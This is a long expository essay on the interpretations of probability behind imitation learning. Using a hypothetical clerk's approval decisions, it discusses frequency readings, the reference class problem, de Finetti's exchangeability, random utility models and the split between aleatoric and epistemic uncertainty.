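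Hájek also objects that the limit could be wrong. A fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, and the frequency of heads would then be 1. By the law of large numbers, such sequences have a total probability of zero, but that does not make them impossible. A determined frequentist can reply that there is no probability apart from the frequency, so a coin that would always land heads was never fair. This reply is consistent, but someone who accepts it can no longer distinguish a clerk who is strongly inclined to approve from one who is undecided and would happen to approve every time, even though the difference would matter to the clerk's colleagues.

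The last of the three objections concerns order. If a series contains infinitely many approvals and infinitely many refusals, the same outcomes can produce different limits. Alternating one approval with one refusal gives a limit of 1/2, while listing two approvals before each refusal gives 2/3, and both orderings include every outcome. Taking the trials in the order in which they happen solves this for repetitions on successive days, but not for reruns of a single moment or for colleagues who all receive the request at once, since no trial in those series comes before another. The objection therefore counts in favour of the "other days" version of the reading.

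These three objections weaken the repeated-trial reading more as an account of what probability is than as a target for an imitator. An engineer only ever compares finite runs and can accept a target that is vague in the third decimal place. The gap between 0.20 and 0.65 is a more serious problem, and running more trials won't close it.

### The reference class problem

That gap is an instance of the reference class problem. A single case usually belongs to many reference classes, each with a different frequency. Suppose the clerk receives a request for an unusually large sum from a returning applicant. She has approved 80% of requests from returning applicants and 45% of requests for large sums, but she has never handled a request that was both. Both frequencies are accurate, and the records give no reason to prefer either one.

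Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, explain why more careful matching does not help. An insurer estimates the probability that a customer named Alice will die within a year by looking at similar customers. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. If the match is less strict, the insurer has to decide which differences to ignore, and those decisions change the estimate. They argue that training a machine-learning model does not avoid this, because the model in effect forms such groups automatically.

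Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing the class. Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable data, but the large request from a returning applicant belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other. Wesley Salmon required the class to be *objectively homogeneous*, meaning that no further division of it would change the frequency. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify this with finite data, since it concerns every possible division. If the clerk's brain is deterministic, the only classes that satisfy Salmon's rule have frequencies of 0 or 1, the same values that rewinding gives.

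A defender of the repeated-trial reading can answer that π(a | h) already specifies its reference class, namely all trials with the history h. Hájek (2007) offers some support for this answer in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, arguing that the problem also affects rival theories of probability, and that part of it disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to a condition. On this view, 0.20 given "strict" and 0.65 given only the request don't conflict, because they are conditional on different things. But he concedes that we still need to know which of these probabilities to rely on when we act. The notation doesn't help with that, since h is whatever the imitator happened to record.

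Roth and Tolbert show that data are more useful when the task is to make many predictions. They consider two models that fit the evidence equally well but often disagree. They put the cases where the first model's prediction is clearly higher than the second's in one group, and the cases where it is clearly lower in another. At least one group is large, and the models cannot both be right about the average outcome in that group. Checking the real outcomes there identifies at least one model that is wrong, and correcting that model makes it more accurate.

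Suppose that for a tenth of all requests, one imitator gives approval a probability of 0.80 and another gives 0.50, while the clerk approves 60% of them. The first imitator's predictions are too high by 0.20. Lowering them to 0.60 reduces its mean squared error on that group by 0.20² = 0.04, and its error over all requests by 0.004. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so a limited number of such corrections must remove all substantial disagreements. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1 end up within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. This guarantee holds with 95% confidence and requires at most about 34,000 examples.

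A hospital system could collect that many examples fairly quickly. A clerk who decides 40 requests a day on 250 days a year would need more than three years. The theorem also assumes the examples come from one unchanging distribution, but her standards could easily shift over three years.

Roth and Tolbert stress that, even with enough data, agreement between models does not show that an individual probability is correct. Two imitators might both give 0.65 for the first request of every day, even though that number matches neither the clerk's strict days nor her lenient ones. If nothing in the record indicates her mood, no group of cases selected from the record would reveal the error.

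### One person or a population

The fourth kind of repetition, in which other people receive the same request, is the closest fit for a language model trained on text by many authors, though it may seem the least natural way to describe one clerk. Such a model learns to predict the next words from the preceding text. If 83% of the authors who answer a certain kind of request approve it, and the text does not reveal who is writing, the model minimises its average log loss by giving approval a probability of 0.83. That target is a frequency across a population, even if each author would always give the same answer.

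Test theorists have long distinguished this kind of frequency from one that belongs to a person. Item response theory gives the probability that a person of a given ability will answer a question correctly. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) contrasts two interpretations of that probability. Suppose it is 0.7. On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, a particular pupil would answer correctly in 70% of Lazarsfeld's brainwashed trials. On the random sampling interpretation, 70% of pupils with that ability answer correctly, and each of them might give the same answer every time. If every pupil takes the test once, the results look the same under both interpretations.

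A model can therefore describe a population well without describing anyone in it. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) discusses a similar claim that he and two colleagues made in 2003, that standard psychometric models explain differences between people. On their view, differences in ability may cause differences in test scores even if ability does not cause scores within a single person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputes this, arguing that anything that causes scores must do so within individuals. If Borsboom is right, even a very accurate population model is weak evidence about how one demonstrator makes her decisions.

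The office of ten clerks shows how much accuracy an imitator can lose by aiming at the population. Suppose again that nine of them approve 85% of such requests and our clerk approves 65%, and that an imitator uses the office-wide 0.83 for everyone. Its expected extra log loss on her decisions is

0.65 · ln(0.65 / 0.83) + 0.35 · ln(0.35 / 0.17) ≈ 0.094

For each of her colleagues the extra loss is only about 0.0015, so the average over the office is about 0.011. The imitator would look nearly perfect in an evaluation of the whole office, although its extra loss on the one clerk who differs is almost nine times the average. If she is the person whose judgement the designers trust, the failure they care about most is hard to see in the average.

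Roth and Tolbert cite findings that equally accurate neural networks often disagree in their predictions. They take this as strong evidence that neural networks still face the reference class problem, even though they can learn from detailed data. Two imitators with the same score on a population could therefore assign quite different probabilities to the same demonstrator's actions.

Adding information about the demonstrator narrows the population. If the text before the request includes fifty of the clerk's past decisions, a good predictor will give more weight to authors whose decisions resemble hers. The target is then the frequency of approval among people with a similar record, which may be much closer to 0.65 than to 0.83. How close it gets depends on whether people who agreed with her on those fifty requests would also agree with her on the next one. For an ordinary request they probably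 would, but if the request is unlike any of the fifty, her record helps little and the prediction again depends mostly on what other people would do.

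## Third reading: an observer's uncertainty

On the observer reading, π(a | h) is the probability that a predictor who knows h should assign to the clerk taking action a, so it should change whenever the predictor learns something relevant. A predictor who reads fifty of her past decisions can move from 0.83 to about 0.65, although nothing about her has changed. A frequency theorist has to describe this as a switch to a narrower population.

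An observer could be 65% sure that the clerk will approve even if her brain is fully deterministic and she retires after this one decision. This reading therefore requires neither randomness in the clerk nor imaginary repetitions of the decision.

### Probability as a price

The best-known defender of this view is the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In a 1974 preface, he coined the slogan "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", meaning that probabilities exist only as people's degrees of belief. He also complained there that attempts to give probability theory a "nobler" or "more scientific" standing had only caused confusion. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reproduces part of the preface.

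The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes his definition, which uses bets. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. An observer who gives approval a probability of 0.67 considers 67 cents the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the clerk approves.

Observers can avoid a guaranteed loss by keeping their prices consistent with the rules of probability. But if the same observer would pay 43 cents for a ticket on refusal, someone could sell them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays a dollar, so the observer loses ten cents whatever the clerk does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

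Real bets are an awkward way to measure belief because people may bluff, and a large bet on sleeping well could keep someone awake. Many subjectivists therefore refer to the odds a person regards as fair, whether or not they bet. An imitator mostly avoids this difficulty because it outputs its probabilities directly. Log loss replaces the bets, since the expected penalty under a predictor's own probabilities is lowest when it reports those probabilities.

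### De Finetti's theorem

In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti used a property called exchangeability to explain why people base probabilities so heavily on frequencies if probabilities are only degrees of belief. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, credits this idea with closing the gap between frequency and belief and making the subjective view credible to statisticians.

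Suppose an observer sees the clerk's first decision on each of several days and knows nothing about her moods. The observer considers "approve, approve, approve, refuse" and "refuse, approve, approve, approve" equally probable. If the same holds for every reordering of every finite run, the decisions are *exchangeable* for that observer. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that for de Finetti exchangeability expresses the observer's information, not a physical property of the sequence.

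Exchangeable decisions usually aren't independent in the observer's probabilities. If they were, the observer could learn nothing about the next decision from past ones. Decisions can be informative about each other without influencing each other.

The theorem is easiest to follow with a pack of cards:

1. Write each of the clerk's next 1,000 decisions on a card, and suppose for the moment that the observer knows that 650 of the cards say "approve".
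2. The observer thinks the order is irrelevant, so the pack might as well be shuffled. The probability that the first two cards both say "approve" is then 650/1,000 × 649/999, or about 0.4223.
3. Two independent decisions with a fixed approval probability of 0.65 would give 0.65² = 0.4225, which is almost the same. The difference disappears as the pack grows.
4. The observer doesn't really know how many cards say "approve", and therefore has to average over every possible proportion.

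For an endless series, the probability of any particular sequence with k approvals in n decisions is

P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ w(θ) dθ

Here θ is a possible long-run frequency of approval, and w(θ) is the weight the observer gives it before seeing any decisions. An observer who thinks the order of the decisions doesn't matter therefore reasons as if the clerk had a fixed but unknown probability of approving.

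Fortini and Petrone's example of drawing balls from an urn shows why the words "as if" matter. The urn's mix of colours is fixed, and the observer just doesn't know it, but the formula is the same as if someone had first picked the mix at random and then drawn balls with replacement. Fortini and Petrone add that the usual shorthand for the theorem can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists. In the clerk's case, θ is a frequency that the observer expects to emerge, and nothing in the clerk's head has to correspond to it.

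The exact result does require an endless series. Suppose office rules force the clerk to approve exactly one of two requests, and the observer has no idea which. The order does not matter to this observer, and each request has an even chance of approval, but the probability of two approvals is zero. No mixture of fixed frequencies gives both of those probabilities. The observer must therefore be willing to treat ever longer series as exchangeable. This requirement is weaker than the one Hájek criticised, because the observer only needs an opinion about an endless series, and there need not be any fact about how it would turn out.

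### Two observers and one clerk

An auditor who has just joined the office has seen the clerk decide one request of this kind on each of four separate days. She approved three of them. The auditor began with a *uniform prior*, which gives every value of θ the same weight. After those four decisions, the weight on θ is proportional to θ³(1 − θ), so the probability that she approves the next request is

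∫ θ⁴(1 − θ) dθ / ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

In general, an observer with this prior who has seen k approvals in n decisions gives (k + 1)/(n + 2).

A more sceptical auditor might start by expecting her to approve about 20% of requests, with as much confidence as if they had already seen ten decisions. After the same four decisions, this auditor gives (3 + 2)/(4 + 10), or about 0.36. The two auditors disagree a lot after four days, but after 1,000 days with 650 approvals, one would give 0.650 and the other 0.646. On de Finetti's account, a probability based on a long record looks like an objective fact about the clerk because people who started with very different opinions have come to agree on it.

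A colleague who has worked with the clerk for years knows how her moods work and how often she approves in each. This morning the colleague has already seen her refuse two requests of this kind. Assuming that her decisions are independent once her mood is fixed,

P(strict | two refusals) = (0.4 × 0.8²) / (0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.994

P(approve) ≈ 0.994 × 0.20 + 0.006 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

Neither observer has made a mistake. If the auditor also saw this morning's refusals but still treated all six decisions as exchangeable, the auditor would give (3 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.50. For the colleague, two refusals this morning mean much more than two refusals last month, so the colleague does not treat the decisions as exchangeable. The colleague would accept only a weaker symmetry, in which decisions can be swapped within a day and whole days can be swapped. Statisticians call such weaker symmetries *partial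 exchangeability*.

On the observer reading, the predictor therefore still faces the reference class problem, which becomes a judgement about which decisions are interchangeable. A frequency theorist has to make that judgement too, but the observer reading explicitly attributes it to the predictor.

The clerk is the same person in every row of this table:

| What the observer knows | Probability of approval |
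|---|---|
| Four decisions on separate days, three of them approvals | 0.67 |
| Her percentages, and no decision from today | 0.65 |
| Her percentages, and one refusal this morning | 0.26 |
| Her percentages, and two refusals this morning | 0.20 |
| Her percentages, and that she is strict today | 0.20 |
| Her complete brain state, if her brain is deterministic | 0 or 1 |

On this reading, the probability that she approves depends on whose information is used, so anyone asking for it has to say whose they mean. The notation π(a | h) includes the record, h, but not the observer's prior. Two auditors with the same record gave 0.67 and 0.36 because they had different priors.

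### Economists and psychologists on one equation

Economists who study choices between a few options, such as taking the bus or driving, have long worked with a version of the observer reading. In a *random utility model*, a person chooses the option with the highest utility, and each utility has a random part. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, writes the utility of option j as

U_j = V_j + ε_j

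where V_j is the average utility of an option with those measured characteristics and ε_j is the random part. The person chooses j over k if ε_k − ε_j < V_j − V_k. If the random parts follow normal distributions, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is Φ((V₁ − V₂)/σ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the random parts. This is the same calculation as for the clerk's noisy estimates of a request's merit, except that the noise was then in her head.

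When the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the model in 1927, he supposed that a person draws a set of utilities at random for each choice and then acts on them. McFadden points out that this is "formally equivalent" to drawing people at random from a population whose members have fixed but differing utilities. Holland's two interpretations of the probability of a correct answer differ in the same way. McFadden thinks economists will find the equivalence appealing because everyone in the population model is consistent and rational.

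In *The structure of random utility models*, Manski (1977) also attributes the randomness to what the analyst fails to observe. On this view, ε_j is whatever the analyst left out of V_j. If the analyst added the clerk's mood to V_j, ε_j would be smaller, even though the clerk would make the same decisions.

The analyst's ignorance also has a structure, and mistaking that structure can lead to wrong predictions. McFadden imagines people who split evenly between a bicycle and a pony, and then adds a second bicycle of a different colour. If the random parts are independent and equally spread, each option gets a third of the choices. But if the split came from fixed tastes for animals or machines, people who wanted a pony would still want one, so the pony would keep half the choices and each bicycle would get a quarter. McFadden finds this second result more plausible. Similarly, an imitator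 could match the clerk on every choice between approving and refusing, and then go wrong when the office introduces conditional approval.

Both groups may be partly right. *Dissecting the random component of utility* argues that unobserved differences between people are only one part of the variability analysts can't explain. The evidence it reviews suggests that the size of the random part also varies within individuals. The analyst's ε for a real clerk would probably include the clerk's mood, facts missing from the file and some inconsistency of her own.

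### What the human remembers

Cohen had to deal with an observer's uncertainty in 2019, when he described an early design for an imitator in an online discussion. The machine chooses most of the actions and calls in a real human only when the expected information from her choice is high enough. She can read the record of what the machine did in her place, but she doesn't remember doing it. A commenter pointed out that this complicates the prediction, because she does remember the actions she chose herself, and the machine's leading models of her might not account for those memories.

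Cohen replied that the machine would hold a probability distribution over the contents of the human's memory. If humans take over one time in a thousand, it would assign a probability of roughly 1/1,000 to her remembering the last action. This number is hard to interpret as randomness in the human, because she either remembers the action or doesn't, and she can normally tell which.

Suppose she approves 90% of requests that resemble one she remembers approving, and 50% of the same requests otherwise. Suppose also that the last request resembled the next one and was approved, and that the machine assigns a probability of 0.001 to her having made that decision herself and still remembering it. The machine's probability that she approves the next request is then 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5004. If it learns that she did make the last decision and still remembers it, the probability rises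 to 0.9.

The commenter still objected that some candidate model would be certain that she remembers. That model would do very well right after she had stepped in, so its weight would rise sharply. If the machine expected this, it might call her in at every step. The commenter suggested telling the machine whether the human had chosen the last action. Cohen agreed that this would work, and added that the models might as well be given the whole record of who chose each action. The definition of a history that he and his colleagues published in 2021 includes this record.

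A record of who acted solves only part of the problem. It shows which decisions a person made, but not which ones she has forgotten, or what happened at home last night that might affect her next decision.

Another problem raised in the same discussion is that the imitator can contradict itself if it samples a new model of the human at each step. If someone asks it twice what the weather is like, one model might place her in sunshine and the next in rain, although every human it could be imitating would give the same answer twice. Cohen proposed sampling consecutive machine actions jointly so that they share one guess about her situation. He conceded that the inconsistency could still appear when a human action came between two machine actions.

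### Predictors that know more than the writer

If the action distribution depends on information, predictors should be able to keep improving as they get more of it. On the first request of the day, a predictor given only the clerk's percentages has an average log loss of 0.647. One that is also given her mood each morning averages 0.319. Adding the brain scanner that split strict mornings into approval rates of 0.05 and 0.35 would lower the loss to 0.288. If her brain is deterministic, a predictor given its complete state could reach zero. Someone who thinks the mood-level probabilities are the real target would expect the improvement to stop at 0.319.

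Yudkowsky (2023) applies this idea to language models in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* also treats them as predictive models of the world. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. A predictor reading from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. With very large primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring is practically impossible.

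The example also shows that, on the observer reading, a full description of the observer has to include its computing power. The product determines the two primes, so the predictor already has all the information it needs, and any remaining uncertainty comes from limited computation. Two predictors with the same history and prior could therefore give different probabilities because one can calculate more.

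In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted on social media, and gives a 20% probability to "mongo" coming next. Its log loss on that word is 1.6, while a predictor that gave "mongo" one chance in a million would have a loss of 13.8. The speaker needs no comparable skill, because whatever she says is human output. Yudkowsky draws the same contrast for mistakes, since an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors isn't necessarily as error-prone as they are.

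One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused Yudkowsky of defending a modest claim, that the training task is prediction, and then concluding something much stronger about what the trained systems are. This criticism seems right, since a training task doesn't determine how the resulting system works inside. Others disputed his statement that the task is "harder than being an actual human", partly because we can learn little from the lowest possible loss about what a particular system can achieve. His examples do support a narrower reading he endorsed, that the task continues to reward greater ability after a system reaches human level.

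How much a smarter predictor gains depends on what the record contains. Online text is full of clues about its writers, some of which only a more capable predictor can use. But the office's record has no trace of the clerk's mood before her first decision of the day, so even the smartest predictor would need another source of information, such as a glimpse of her face, to improve on 0.65 for that request.

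### Whose fact is it?

One objection to the observer reading is that it makes the probabilities describe the machine rather than the person. People in an office who want a stand-in for the clerk may feel cheated when they learn that its probabilities reflect the limits of the machine's information. Installing a camera would change the 0.65 without changing the clerk's character.

A related worry is that a degree of belief cannot be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold absurd opinions whose probabilities are still perfectly consistent with one another. An extreme subjectivist has no standard like truth by which to criticise those opinions.

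One reply uses frequencies as a check. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that a person's confidence that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome should, in general, equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies in this way, so that the clerk approves 65% of the requests to which it gives 0.65. Her behaviour can then show that a predictor is wrong. But a predictor that gives 0.65 every morning and one that sees her mood and gives 0.95 or 0.20 can both be calibrated. The second will have lower log loss on average, so her behaviour can also show which of two calibrated predictors is better informed.

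People also defer to others who know more. The philosopher Haim Gaifman described an *expert* as someone whose probability a person would adopt on learning it:

P(A | the expert's probability of A is x) = x

Lewis's Principal Principle has the same form as deference to an expert, with objective chance in the expert's place. On the observer reading, people can defer to better-informed observers without appealing to objective chance. The auditor who gave 0.67 should switch to 0.20 after hearing from the colleague who saw this morning's refusals, and both should defer to a laboratory with a reliable scan of the clerk's brain. Observers can therefore rank their predictions without any of them needing to have the clerk's true probability.

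Timothy Williamson's idea of *evidential probability* comes closest to the notation π(a | h). An evidential probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes or what the objective chances are. If h is the evidence, π(a | h) concerns the relation between the clerk and a record of her behaviour. A relation can be factual without being a fact about the observer's mind, as with her distance from the nearest railway station, which would change if the station moved.

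The comparison with distance is imperfect, because evidence supports a claim only relative to some starting view of what is plausible. Williamson assumes one such view is correct, but some philosophers doubt that evidential probabilities exist at all. The prior in Cohen and colleagues' imitator raises the same problem.

The choice of prior hardly matters for requests the clerk handles every week, because her record soon outweighs it. But when she faces a kind of request she has never seen, the probability depends almost entirely on the prior. If her earlier decisions have no bearing on the new request, the auditor with the uniform prior gives approval a probability of 0.50, and the sceptical auditor gives it 0.20. An office that took either number for a fact about the clerk would be mistaking the auditor's uncertainty for randomness in her decisions.

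## Whether data can tell the three readings apart

The two auditors could settle their disagreement by watching the clerk decide enough requests of the new kind, but watching her may never show whether she decides at random or only seems to. List and Pivato's deterministic "book" can reproduce any behaviour, so no record of her decisions can rule it out. But a book that contains her whole future is a very long explanation, so it seems that a learner that prefers short explanations should reject it.

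### A coin or a list

Suppose the clerk decides N requests so finely balanced that her decisions look like fair coin flips. A short program can model her by giving each decision a probability of ½. Its log loss, using base-2 logarithms, is 1 bit per decision, or N bits in total. A deterministic program can store all N decisions and output them in order. Its loss is zero, but the stored list makes it about N bits longer.

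The prior that Cohen and colleagues suggest gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. After seeing the record, the learner multiplies this weight by the probability that the program gave to the record. If the coin program is r bits long, and the list program is d bits long without its list, the results are

coin: 2⁻ʳ × 2⁻ᴺ

list: 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺ᴺ⁾ × 1

The ratio between them is 2ᵈ⁻ʳ, which does not depend on N, so the learner's relative confidence in the two programs is the same after ten decisions as after ten million. If the list program needs 20 more bits of code than the coin program, the learner assigns the coin program about a million times the probability of the list program. But it assigned the same odds before the clerk decided anything, and a different programming language could reverse them.

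The prior makes the long list very improbable, but this doesn't favor the coin program, because that program gives the actual record an equally tiny probability.

A deterministic program usually can't be much shorter than the list. There are 2ᴺ possible records and fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one record in 1,024 can be produced by a program that short.

The tie also holds when her choices are uneven. If she approves with probability 0.8 at every step, the random program loses about 722 bits over 1,000 decisions. Standard compression can store a typical list of these decisions in about 722 bits, compared with 1,000 for a plain list, because approvals are common and need less space. To unpack the list, the deterministic program has to contain the odds of 0.8 and 0.2, so it is in effect the random program with the outcomes written in.

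Both kinds of program also lead to the same predictions. Each further balanced decision adds one entry to the list, and "approve" takes as much space as "refuse". A learner that averages over the two extended lists therefore gives each action a probability of ½, as the coin program does. De Finetti's theorem describes an observer who reasons as if the clerk had fixed odds, but an observer who is certain that the clerk has no odds arrives at the same number here.

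Only a pattern in the decisions can break the tie. If a rule that takes 100 bits to write down reproduces 1,000 balanced decisions, it beats the coin program by about 900 bits, and the learner should be almost certain of it. A record can therefore show that apparently random choices follow a simple rule, but it can't show that no rule exists. The random-number generators in ordinary computers are short deterministic programs, yet their output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the starting value. If the clerk's brain is deterministic, the rule behind her decisions depends on the states of billions of cells that nobody recorded. For someone who has only the office's files, writing down that rule would take at least as many bits as listing the decisions.

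### Splitting the uncertainty about the clerk

Data can answer a more modest question, which is how much of the uncertainty about the clerk would disappear if the imitator knew some particular fact. *Entropy*, written H, is the lowest average log loss that a predictor can reach with given information. Let A be her decision on the first request of the day and M her mood. Then

H(A) = H(A | M) + I(A; M)

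0.934 = 0.461 + 0.473 bits

The 0.934 and 0.461 are the losses given earlier for a predictor that doesn't use her mood (0.647) and one that does (0.319), converted to bits. The second loss averages 0.286 bits on lenient days and 0.722 on strict ones. The difference between the two losses, 0.473 bits, is the *mutual information* between her mood and her decision, meaning the average reduction in log loss from learning her mood.

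Her mood therefore accounts for 51% of the entropy. If we measure uncertainty by variance instead, the total of 0.2275 splits into 0.0925 and 0.135, and her mood accounts for the 0.135, or 59%. Mood's share thus depends partly on the measure. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that the entropy version has been criticized and that researchers have proposed a variance-based alternative.

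An imitator that has never seen the clerk also lacks the long-run percentages. If it gives 0.50 for every first request, its average loss is 1 bit. Different kinds of information remove different parts of that bit:

- More examples of first requests remove 0.066 bits, most of it quickly. An imitator that uses the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule is within about 0.007 bits of the 0.934 limit after 100 days.
- Observing her mood each morning, once the imitator knows how she decides in each mood, removes another 0.473 bits. A million more first requests would not remove any of this, since they don't reveal today's mood.
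- The last 0.461 bits remain unless someone finds a further source of information.

### What counts as irreducible

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Supposedly, *aleatoric* uncertainty is irreducible and *epistemic* uncertainty shrinks with more information. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most of the literature connects aleatoric uncertainty with repeating the same experiment, and epistemic uncertainty with a state of knowledge. The repeated-trial reading would then be about aleatoric uncertainty, and the observer reading about epistemic uncertainty. If the division were a fact about the clerk, data might show how much of π(a | h) belongs to each reading.

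Several recent papers deny that the division is a fact of that sort. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, whose uncertainty people normally treat as aleatoric. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and the same uncertainty would then count as epistemic. The paper concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model. The same is true of the clerk's last 0.461 bits, because a good enough brain scan could reduce them.

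Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. The definition is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. The measure is the mutual information between the outcome and some hidden fact. In Young's example, the hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false, and it determines the answer in one kind of situation. All the training data come from another kind, where the answers are coin flips regardless of the hidden fact.

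In the office, the hidden fact might be whether the clerk approves her relatives' requests, and the record might contain only strangers' requests. The measure classifies all of the uncertainty about a relative's request, one bit, as epistemic. But by the definition it isn't epistemic, because no number of strangers' requests would reduce it, although watching her decide one relative's request would remove it completely.

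Young's solution is to separate uncertainty that collecting more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only a different kind of observation would remove. This distinction fits the clerk well, although Young's hidden fact stays the same and the clerk's mood changes daily.

The contradiction is exact only when the informative cases never appear in the data. If they are rare, more data will eventually help, but the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to how often they occur. If one request in 10,000 comes from a relative, a record of 5,000 requests has a 61% chance of containing none.

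Young also criticises using the disagreement among several trained networks to measure what the model has yet to learn, as Huang and colleagues did with their driver. In one simulation, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the uncertainty it was supposed to measure stayed at 0.368. The networks had all learned the same hedged prediction, and none had learned the hidden fact. Young deliberately chose a problem on which every network could find the best hedge, and networks may keep disagreeing for longer on harder problems. Even so, agreement among imitators is poor evidence that the remaining spread comes from the demonstrator.

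Other critics think that two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the pair for many concepts. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between them a modelling choice and adds a category for uncertainty about whether the analyst has the right variables. If the office's analysts had not thought of the clerk's mood, they would have attributed all 0.934 bits to chance.

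### Teachers who vary

The split can be useful even if it doesn't reveal what is ultimately random. In *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers*, Nguyen and Daumé (2020) applied it to a system that learns from several teachers and has to decide when to ask for help. They call the spread in each teacher's own actions *intrinsic* uncertainty and the differences between teachers *extrinsic* uncertainty. They separate both from *model* uncertainty, which comes from the system having learned too little. If we treat the lenient and strict clerks as two teachers, the intrinsic part is 0.461 bits and the extrinsic part is 0.473 bits.

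They simulated teaching by one deterministic teacher, one random teacher, two identical random teachers, and two deterministic teachers with different habits. During training, the learner saw which teacher had answered. In a small grid world where every route reached the goal, the learner recovered the differences well. With the one random teacher, it learned an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.72 and an extrinsic uncertainty of zero. With the two deterministic teachers, it learned an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.05 and an extrinsic uncertainty of 0.56.

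The results were much less clear in a harder task, following written directions through photographs of real buildings. The learner attributed an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.21 to the deterministic teacher and 0.27 to the random one. Most of the apparent randomness was therefore present even when the teacher had none, presumably because the learner couldn't work out the right step from the photographs and directions. Anyone who estimates a human's randomness from the output of a fitted model risks the same error, and has no deterministic version of the human to compare against.

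The source of the uncertainty affects when an imitator should ask for help. If one teacher prefers to turn left and another prefers to turn right, and both routes work, a learner that has copied them perfectly will still be unsure which way a teacher would turn. If it asks for help whenever its uncertainty is high, it will never stop asking. In the building task, a learner using a rule based on intrinsic uncertainty asked for help on 30.5% of steps with the deterministic teacher and on 38.9% with the random one. Under Nguyen and Daumé's alternative, the learner asks when it predicts that it won't make enough progress alone, and the rate rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%. This rule needs teachers who can report the distance to the goal, which the clerk's office could not easily supply.

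Estimating model uncertainty directly was difficult too. With few samples, the estimate rose during training when the teachers differed, although model uncertainty should fall as the learner gains experience. With 50 samples, the estimate fell as it should, but this took much more computation.

### Why a second answer helps

Nguyen and Daumé's learner had a label for who gave each answer, but the clerk's decisions have no label for mood. A second decision from the same day can partly substitute for that label.

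Let y be 1 if she approves and 0 if she refuses, let p be her probability of approving that day, and let q be the imitator's prediction. With one decision, the average squared error is

E[(y − q)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The formula adds the spread in her decisions to the imitator's error about p, and a single decision gives no way to separate them. A clerk whose probability is 0.65 every day and a clerk whose mood switches it between 0.95 and 0.20 both produce an average squared error of 0.2275 when q is 0.65. With two decisions that are independent given p, the spread cancels:

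E[(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)] = (p − q)²

This is zero for the steady clerk. For the moody clerk it averages 0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.135, the part of the variance that comes from her mood.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method. They train a model to predict pairs of answers and let it see one while it predicts the other. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. An imitator that sees the clerk approve one request should raise its probability of approval for a second request that day from 0.65 to about 0.86. With the steady clerk, the probability should stay at 0.65. Multiplying 0.65 by the increase of 0.208 gives 0.135 again.

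Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the size of this adjustment correctly measures its average squared error about the true probabilities. A small adjustment therefore guarantees that the predictions are usually close to the true probabilities. If the measured variance is 0.0005, the true probability lies within 0.1 of the prediction in at least 95% of such cases. At the clerk's 0.135, the same formula gives a margin of 1.64, which is wider than the whole range of probabilities. An adjustment this large shows that the imitator is missing something important, but doesn't identify what is missing.

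For yes-or-no answers, a separate set of answer pairs also gives valid intervals for the true probabilities, even if the model is badly calibrated and without assuming what form those probabilities take. Earlier work had shown that this is generally impossible with one answer per case. The guarantee holds on average over cases, so the interval for one unusual request could still be wrong.

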